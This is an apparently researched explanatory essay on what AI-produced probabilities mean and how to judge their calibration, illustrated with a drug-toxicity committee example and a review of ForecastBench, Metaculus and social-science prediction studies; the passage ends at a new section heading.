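# Calibrating and reporting probabilities produced by AI systems in high-stakes scientific decisions

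## What an AI system's probability is and how it is checked

AI systems now attach probabilities to scientific claims, such as that a hypothesis is true, an experiment will work, or a substance is dangerous. Meteorologists have issued probabilities for about a century, and many of the methods for judging them come from weather forecasting. The best-known test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of no use. Some of the numbers that AI systems produce are not forecasts of events, so checking a number has to start with establishing what it means.

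Suppose a drug developer's safety committee must choose between paying for an extra safety study of a new compound and going straight to testing it in the first patients. The committee asks an AI system whether the compound damages the liver, and the system gives a 90% probability that it does. At least five different procedures could have produced that number.

### Where a "90%" can come from

The system may be a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, here "toxic" and "not toxic". It gives each class a score, and the scores add up to one. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give two reasons not to read such a score as a probability. First, developers train the classifier to get the labels right, so outputs scored at 99.9% are not necessarily correct more often than outputs scored at 95%. They add that the usual training method penalises confident errors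 on the training data, but this doesn't reliably produce calibration. Second, the classifier has no "none of the above" option. A classifier for handwritten zip codes must divide 100% among the ten digits even if the image shows a squashed bug, and a toxicity classifier must divide 100% between its two classes even if the molecule is unlike any in its training data.

If the system is a language model, the 90% may be the probability of a word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. An engineer can ask whether the compound is toxic and read off the probability of "Yes". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a common variant called P(True), in which the engineer shows the model a question and its own full answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token that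 stands for "True".

The probability a language model assigns to a word is different from the probability of an event. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes three distributions that researchers often treat as one. The completion distribution describes how people continue a text, the response distribution describes what a good answerer would say, and the event distribution describes how often things happen in the world.

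The main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Writers mention heads more often than tails, so a model that has learned from their text may give the word "heads" a probability above 60% for reasons unrelated to this coin. If the model is asked to predict a toss, the best policy is to say "heads" every time, which is right in 60% of tosses, while any mixture of answers is right less often. An ideal answerer would therefore give the word "heads" a probability of 1. Only the event distribution gives heads a probability of 0.6.

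The probability a model gives to words can differ from the probability of the event they describe in other ways too. After "Paris is the capital of", the model's probability for France is split among all the strings that mean France, so their probabilities have to be added up. Language models tend to favour "green" as the colour of a banana, presumably because few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. If a model reproduced the spread of American opinion, about a tenth of its conversations would contain the claim that the Earth is flat. For the committee, a 0.9 on "Yes" might reflect how documents of this sort usually continue, or it might mean only that "Yes" is more likely than not to be right.

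Word probabilities also depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, holding each model's answers fixed and changing only the text before them. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. Compared with the answers' accuracy, which was the same in both contexts, the scores were too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and too high after the original prompt in all 20. These are small models on factual questions, though the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Under the original prompt, the token scores still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated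 confidence did.

Stated confidence, or verbalised probability, is a probability that a language model writes out as text when asked for one. Wagner and Abend find that, of the common ways to get a probability from a language model, only this one is meant to estimate the event distribution. The evidence on whether it succeeds is mixed. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* tested 17 models on outcomes from US Census data. Scores read from the answer tokens were quite informative but badly miscalibrated, and asking for a probability in words improved calibration substantially in every instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests). But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Position*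 (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, adds that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the stated probability barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

A model's verbalised confidence is its probability that its answer is correct, which can differ from the probability of the hypothesis. For example, "not toxic, 90% confident" implies a 10% chance of toxicity, but if a spreadsheet keeps only the confidence column, the figure could be misread as a 90% chance. The written figure also leaves out the other figures the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the ten digits the model could write after "0.", weighted by their probabilities, with each digit standing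 for the middle of its range (9 for 0.95, 8 for 0.85). A model that puts 50% on the digit 9, 30% on 8 and 20% on 5 will most likely write 0.9, but the average is 0.84.

The 90% could instead be a share of repeated answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses, asks a model n times whether a hypothesis is true and counts the k replies of "true" (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). It represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The mean is (1 + k)/(2 + n), so 28 "true" replies out of 30 give 29/32, or about 0.91. Asking 300 times instead of 30 makes the curve narrower, but the extra replies only measure more precisely how often this model says "true"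 to this prompt and add no evidence about the hypothesis itself. The result also depends on the prompt's contents. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), a follow-up, points out that if the prompt leaves out earlier findings, a hypothesis that those findings already imply can still register as a surprise.

A model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer is true. One reason, illustrated by Wagner and Abend's coin, is that a good answerer repeats its best guess every time, however unsure it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with 50 replies to each question. An older model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and on those its majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller exploratory check on three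 more recent Claude models found a similar pattern. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

Last, the committee may have the output of an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. An ensemble yields two numbers, the average and the spread. Predictions of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 average 0.90, and so do predictions of 0.70, 1.00 and 1.00, but the second set has a wider spread. Rudner and Toner explain that the spread is informative because the models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. They also explain that if all the models make the same mistake, the spread is small even though the answer is wrong. The spread measures how closely the models agree, so a spread of two percentage points does not mean the chance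 of error is 2%.

The committee wants the probability that follows from a scientific model and the observed evidence, whichever language model someone consults and however they word the evidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines this probability as the target. No classifier score, word probability, written figure, share of answers or ensemble output is guaranteed to equal it. Some may come close, which can be checked by comparing them with outcomes.

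### Comparing the numbers with what happened

A model is calibrated if P(event | π) = π for every probability π it states. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives a practical test, which groups many forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's stated probability with the share of events that happened. The model is overconfident in a range if fewer events happened than the stated probability implies, and underconfident if more did.

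Suppose the committee's system has assessed 100 compounds in the past, and later studies have settled every case.

| Model's figure | Compounds | Toxic | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Half of the 100 compounds were toxic. That 50% is the base rate, the share of cases in a defined group in which the event happens. The model is poorly calibrated because it gave a probability of 0.9 where it should have given 0.7, and 0.1 where it should have given 0.3.

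The system's probabilities still show some discrimination, however, meaning that they tend to be higher for events that happen than for events that don't. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic compound gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here a toxic compound gets 0.9 and a harmless one 0.1 in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and the two tie in 42%, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.7 and 0.3, or with 0.02 and 0.01, would not change it.

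Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group of forecasts. Both gaps in the table are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.20. ECE can be zero even when forecasts are uninformative or miscalibrated. Half of the compounds are toxic, so a model that assigns 0.5 to every compound has an ECE of zero, but its forecasts don't help the committee distinguish one compound from another. Errors can also cancel within a group. For example, a group might contain 20 forecasts of 0.85, of which 19 come true, and 20 forecasts of 0.95, of which 17 come true. The average forecast and the observed frequency (36/40) are both 0.90, so the group's gap is zero even though each kind of forecast was off by 0.10.

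### The Brier score and its parts

The score most in use for probability forecasts goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In its present form the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores for two-way questions are twice today's. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

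Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by writing down something other than their real opinion. Statisticians now call such a score a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its actual belief. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

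and this is smallest when p = q. Plain distance from the outcome lacks the property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and states 0.7 expects an average distance of 0.42, and by stating 1.0 it cuts that to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Strict propriety secures honesty about a belief, and the belief may still be a bad one. It also has no influence on a language model unless developers use the score to train the model or to choose between models.

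A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, reads lower Brier scores as better calibration, which is a common shortcut and not quite right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the score apart. As Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out, if the forecaster uses K distinct values,

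Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Here Pₖ is a stated value, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster used it, fₖ is how often the event happened those times, and b is the base rate. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a high value is bad. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, measures how far the frequencies fₖ lie from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the cases.

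For the 100 compounds, reliability is ½(0.7 − 0.9)² + ½(0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, resolution is ½(0.7 − 0.5)² + ½(0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as assigning 0.5 to every compound. The model's sorting is informative, but its probabilities are too extreme, which cancels the benefit. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 reduces reliability to zero, leaves the other two terms unchanged, and lowers the Brier score to 0.21.

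Siegert introduced a way to compute the same terms by subtraction. Reliability is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the restated ones (0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04). Resolution is the score of the constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the restated ones, also 0.04. The method works for other scores too, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already shown that every proper score splits in this way. Real forecasts often take many distinct values, so an analyst has to group them. Murphy's three terms then no longer add up exactly, and if there are nearly as many groups as forecasts, the observed frequencies are mostly noise.

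The cancellation in the example is realistic. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models on biological hypotheses, half of them true. The models had AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always giving a probability of 0.5.

Restating 0.9 as 0.7 is a simple case of recalibration, which corrects stated probabilities using a function fitted to past cases. It relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a model on and the cases people use it for. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco roads and then encounters snow in Boston. They stress that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed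 to stay well calibrated outside it.

A change in the base rate alone can make a calibrated probability wrong. Suppose the next 100 compounds come from a safer chemical family and only 10 are toxic, while the model still assigns 0.9 to 70% of toxic compounds and 30% of harmless ones. It will then assign 0.9 to about 7 toxic compounds and 27 harmless ones. Only 21% of that group is toxic, so even the corrected figure of 0.7 is now far too high, although the AUROC is still 0.70. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured calibration on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions, averaging stated confidence over the repeated answers that formed the majority. Before the paper's own correction, ECE was 17.62 percentage points in-distribution and 30.53 out-of-distribution. Part of that difference may come from harder questions.

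### When a wrong number changes the decision

The extra study costs the committee C and entirely prevents the loss L that would occur if the compound were toxic. Without the study, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability that the compound is toxic. The study is therefore cheaper on average when p × L exceeds C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose the study costs C = 1 and skipping it for a toxic compound causes a loss of L = 5, so the threshold for running the study is a 0.2 probability of toxicity. If the system gives a compound a probability of 0.1, the expected loss from skipping the study is 0.5, which is less than the study's cost, so the committee skips it. But 30% of the compounds given 0.1 turn out to be toxic, so the expected loss is actually 1.5 and the committee should have run the study. Of the 50 compounds in that group, 15 are toxic, so skipping the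 study for all of them causes a loss of 15 × 5 = 75, while studying them all would cost 50.

Miscalibration doesn't always matter this much. The table gives the total cost over the 100 compounds at three study prices, with L fixed at 5.

| Figures the committee uses | C = 1 (threshold 0.2) | C = 2 (threshold 0.4) | C = 4 (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 0.9 and 0.1 | 125 | 175 | 275 |
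| Restated 0.7 and 0.3 | 100 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.5 for every compound | 100 | 200 | 250 |

A miscalibrated probability does harm when the decision threshold falls between the stated probability and the real one, here between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.9. In those ranges the committee would do better to ignore the model and use the base rate. At a threshold of 0.4 the exaggeration does no harm, and the model's sorting saves 25. The Brier score averages over thresholds, so two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how useful they are to a committee with a particular threshold.

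High stakes usually mean that L is large compared with C, which lowers the threshold. If the loss is a hundred times the cost of the precaution, the committee should act when the probability is above 1%, so it should act if the true probability is 3% but not if it is 0.5%. Measuring ordinary accuracy won't reveal errors at probabilities this low. Rudner and Toner make a similar point about eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though a classifier would label neither as likely diseased.

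Calibrated probabilities therefore let a committee set its threshold at C/L before it has seen any outcomes. ICLR Blogposts makes this argument with the example of a bank that lends money according to predicted default. It adds that a bank with enough past outcomes doesn't need calibration, since it can try different cut-offs on any score that ranks the cases correctly and keep the most profitable one. A committee with the record of the 100 compounds could likewise learn to order the study even when the model's probability is 0.1. Many scientific questions take years to resolve, so committees that face them have few outcomes for tuning a threshold and depend more heavily on calibration.

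### What calibration leaves open

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts and establishes little about single cases. ICLR Blogposts illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time and three perfectly calibrated models that estimate its chance of being right on each image. The first model assigns 0.5 to every image, so a user cannot tell which images to set aside as doubtful. The second assigns 0.6 to half of the images and 0.4 to the rest, and a user who keeps only the first half gets 60% accuracy. The third assigns 0.8 and 0.2, and keeping the first half gives 80%. An overconfident model that assigns 0.9 and 0.7 to those same two halves also lets the user reach 80%, but only if the user has outcomes showing that the cut-off belongs between the two values. A user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the overconfident estimates would keep every image, because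 the estimates average 0.8, and would get 50%.

The reason is that P(event | π) is an average over all the cases that received the figure π. Of the 50 compounds at the corrected figure of 0.7, 35 were toxic. Perhaps 30 of the 50 belonged to one chemical family, in which 27 were toxic, and the other 20 to a second family, in which 8 were toxic. The figure 0.7 is then calibrated for the whole group but too low for the first family (90%) and much too high for the second (40%). If the compound now before the committee belongs to the second family and the study costs C = 3, the threshold is 0.6, so using 0.7 instead of 0.4 leads to the wrong choice. Checking each family separately would catch this error if someone thinks to divide the cases by family and each family has enough cases.

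Calibration can't be checked for a single compound. That would mean running the same case many times and counting the results, but a hypothesis about one compound resolves only once. If the committee hears "90%" and the compound proves harmless, that outcome alone doesn't show that the figure was wrong or that paying for the study was a mistake. If the true probability of harm is 0.3 and the threshold for paying for the study is 0.2, the study is the right choice even though the compound has a 70% chance of being harmless.

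Even for a group of predictions, judging calibration takes a fair number of outcomes. If a model gives each of 50 compounds a 0.9 probability of being toxic and only 35 are, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. If it gives the same probability to each of ten compounds and seven are toxic, the observed frequency is still 70%, but seven or fewer would be toxic about 7% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

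## The view that a good forecasting record justifies using the number

Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and few human experts have enough of them. A toxicologist advising a drug company may give a dozen opinions a year, mostly in words like "probably", and nobody calculates her Brier score. A language model can assign probabilities to thousands of questions in a day, and an evaluator can score them all once the outcomes are known.

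On one view, an AI system's probability should be used if the system has a good forecasting record, because past forecasts are the best evidence about any forecaster, whether it is a person, a formula or a language model. There are good reasons to expect poor results from numbers based on word probabilities or repeated answers, but good results over thousands of questions would remove most of the doubt. On this view, a committee has no good reason to ignore a machine if it would listen to a person with the same record.

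The committee also has to compare the model with whatever it would use instead, which is often an expert whose forecasts have never been scored, or no number at all. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), hiring a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system is much faster and can do research that few people would attempt. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

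All this assumes that the model made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes. Researchers often test models on past events, and a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it with a search tool. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe both kinds of leak and call for live tests, which use events that haven't happened yet. Because of such leaks, *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept tests on past events as conclusive evidence that AI systems match superforecasters. ForecastBench is the best-known live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

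### How ForecastBench scores a forecaster

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has two kinds of question (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people trade or state probabilities, so each question already has a crowd probability (the "market price" for short). Software writes the dataset questions by filling templates from regularly updated data. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give up to eight answers to each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

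The organisers fix each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due. They record the market price on that day and include it in the prompt. Teams in the tournament may give their systems search tools, combine several models or train them further. The institute waits 50 days before listing a new entry so that enough questions can resolve. The overall score gives equal weight to market and dataset questions.

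In July 2024 the institute put 200 of the questions to superforecasters and used their median answer as the human benchmark. The superforecasters clearly beat the best language model of the time (p < 0.001). The best models did only about as well as the median answer in a survey of the general public.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, note that the 2024 superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions. A plain Brier score would favour whoever got easier questions, so the institute subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty. For market questions in the tournament, that measure is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

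Suppose the market price is 0.9, a forecaster states 0.8, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03. On a harder question, the price is 0.5, the forecaster states 0.6, and the event happens again. The errors are 0.16 and 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.09. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market, and a score of zero means the two matched.

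The institute then converts the average to a scale called the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. If a is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C))

Dominus (2026) does this calculation for the superforecasters in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that recomputes ForecastBench's scores from its public data and code. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so a is −0.0173. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6.

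The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April because the newer questions were harder and C had risen. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

### The claim of likely parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

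The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. This result fits equal accuracy well, but a test with too few questions to detect a real difference can also give a high p-value.

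The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, and it cautions that the statistical comparison with newer models becomes less reliable as time passes. It also says that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than beating them. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

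Another organisation, the forecasting site Metaculus, does have a recent human baseline. It runs a tournament in which AI systems ("bots") and ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

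| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). This supports the institute's claim, because these people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

The figures somewhat overstate the bots' performance. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the spring comparison used the ten bots that finished highest, and someone who needed a forecast in January couldn't have known which ones those would be. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot.

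### Objections to the baseline and the questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, replied to the parity claim within about a week. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, mainly objects that the claim compares improving machines with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals, so a team that discussed and revised its forecasts might have been harder to match.

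This is a fair objection to the word "superforecasters", but the benchmark is stronger than it may sound, because it is the median of many people's answers, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the individuals who contribute to it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model.

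Good Judgment also cited the Metaculus tournaments, saying the professionals had led by a large margin every quarter. That was a reasonable reading of the results up to mid-2025, but it no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons.

Good Judgment also objects to the subject matter of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often call for judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment notes that the institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a temperature series settles these, but Good Judgment's clients want forecasts about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already pointed out that the resolved questions tend to have short horizons.

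Dominus also reports that half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so much of the market score comes from events whose outcomes the crowd already considers nearly certain.

Despite this objection, a user with questions about sports or temperature can rely on scores earned on questions of that sort. But a committee with an unusual question about a poorly studied risk should give the scores much less weight, because they average over mostly short-term, well-documented questions.

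The difficulty adjustment also assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every kind of question, but Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market where the price is near 0.5. The difference between the extremes is about 0.035 for the average entry, twice the superforecasters' margin. Two equally skilled groups could therefore get different scores if their mixes of questions differed. In this case the effect nearly cancels out, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix moves their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

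### How much of the skill comes from the market price

Good Judgment's third complaint was that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A model that repeats the price with small changes will get a good Brier score because the market is accurate. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Since both groups had the prices, the models had no unfair advantage from them, but it is hard to tell how much either group contributed beyond the prices.

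Dominus's post measures this by asking what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The figures are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date, ten days later | 72.3 |
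| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

The two rows for the baseline models come from an experiment within the benchmark, in which the institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Without the price, these models did hardly better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Even with it, they did worse than they would have by copying the price unchanged.

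Almost all of these models' measured skill on market questions came from the people who set the price. For a question that has no market, the score of 68.1 would be irrelevant and 51.5 would be the better guide. Whether a copied number is acceptable as an estimate also depends on where it came from.

The experiment doesn't show how the leading tournament entries work, because those entries have no matching runs without the market price. An earlier Cassi system allows a partial comparison. Bastani and colleagues explain that Cassi first makes a forecast and then, if it differs a lot from the market price, asks a language model to reconsider. This step improved the Brier score by almost 0.01, at a time when the superforecasters led by 0.017. The step was therefore valuable, but the system was already competitive without it. Its searches may also have found market prices.

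Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, randomly resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score might vary. Since 527 tests will produce some impressive results by luck, Dominus applied a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

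The adjusted score takes the price on the due date as its zero, although the post says the 442 entries lost to "the price they were shown". The due-date price reflected ten more days of news, and over 3,175 questions its Brier score was 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the price in the prompt. An entry could therefore improve a little on the price in its prompt and still be among the 442. The post also has a simpler count that compares entries directly with the prompt price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster who copied that price, although this count involves no significance test.

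"None better" also includes the superforecasters. Before the correction, the p-value for their advantage over the market was 0.017, and for Cassi's it was 0.004. Dominus argues that readers can accept both uncorrected values because others had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out after it had come top on largely the same questions. The result gives no reason to prefer the people to the machine. Both probably add something to the market price, but the evidence for each is weak.

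A forecast that resembles the market price isn't necessarily copied from it, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. Dominus states that the analysis can't identify the mechanism.

Other tests of models against markets have had mixed results. Good Judgment summarises one by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment says that its own forecasters did better, for instance by staying at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores 0 and a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064, which is a tiny difference, but a forecast of 100% gets the worst possible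 score if the event doesn't happen.

Betting is a more demanding test, because a system that only copies the market price should not be expected to profit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with the prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. This result is encouraging but covers only about three months. The same article mentions a developer at Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it mostly shows what the luckiest or most skilled of many bettors can achieve.

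Language models also have a little forecasting ability without a market price or a search tool. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions that Polymarket had already resolved. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Neither of the two smaller Qwen models beat the base rate, and one did worse.

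Some of the Claude models had training data that extended past the start of the "later" period, so they may have known some outcomes. Claude Opus 4.1's data probably ended in March 2025, early enough to avoid this problem. It had the best score, 0.183, which is about 15% better than the base rate. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with market prices, so their results don't show how far this unaided skill falls short of the crowd's.

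### Predicting the results of social science experiments

ForecastBench's questions are mostly about news, prices and statistics. The closest thing to a large forecasting record in science is in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, committing to their methods in advance, which makes it less likely that the archive contains only favorable results.

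In a typical experiment of this kind, some participants read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The team gave GPT-4 the experimental material and profiles of imaginary participants, including their age, education, ethnicity, gender and political party. The model predicted how each one would answer, and the team compared the simulated groups as it would real ones.

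The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive (476 effects and 105,165 participants). The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the accuracy did not depend on the results being in that data.

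The team also checked forecasts of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology's School of Economics and Finance. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasts showed the same pattern. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points and the model predicts 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect.

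The error would matter to a researcher planning a study, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. A researcher who believed an effect was twice its true size would recruit only a quarter of the participants required. Halving the predictions would remove most of the error on average, if the new experiment resembled those in the archive.

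To turn a corrected prediction of an effect into a probability, a researcher would need to know how large the errors in past predictions were. Suppose the corrected prediction for a message is +2 points, and past errors followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that the real effect is positive would then be about 84%. The archive makes this calculation possible, but a strong correlation alone doesn't show that the resulting probabilities would be calibrated.

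Results elsewhere in the behavioural sciences are uneven. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment correlated at 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on published field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies of gender and studies in non-Western settings.

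### Where such a record justifies using the number

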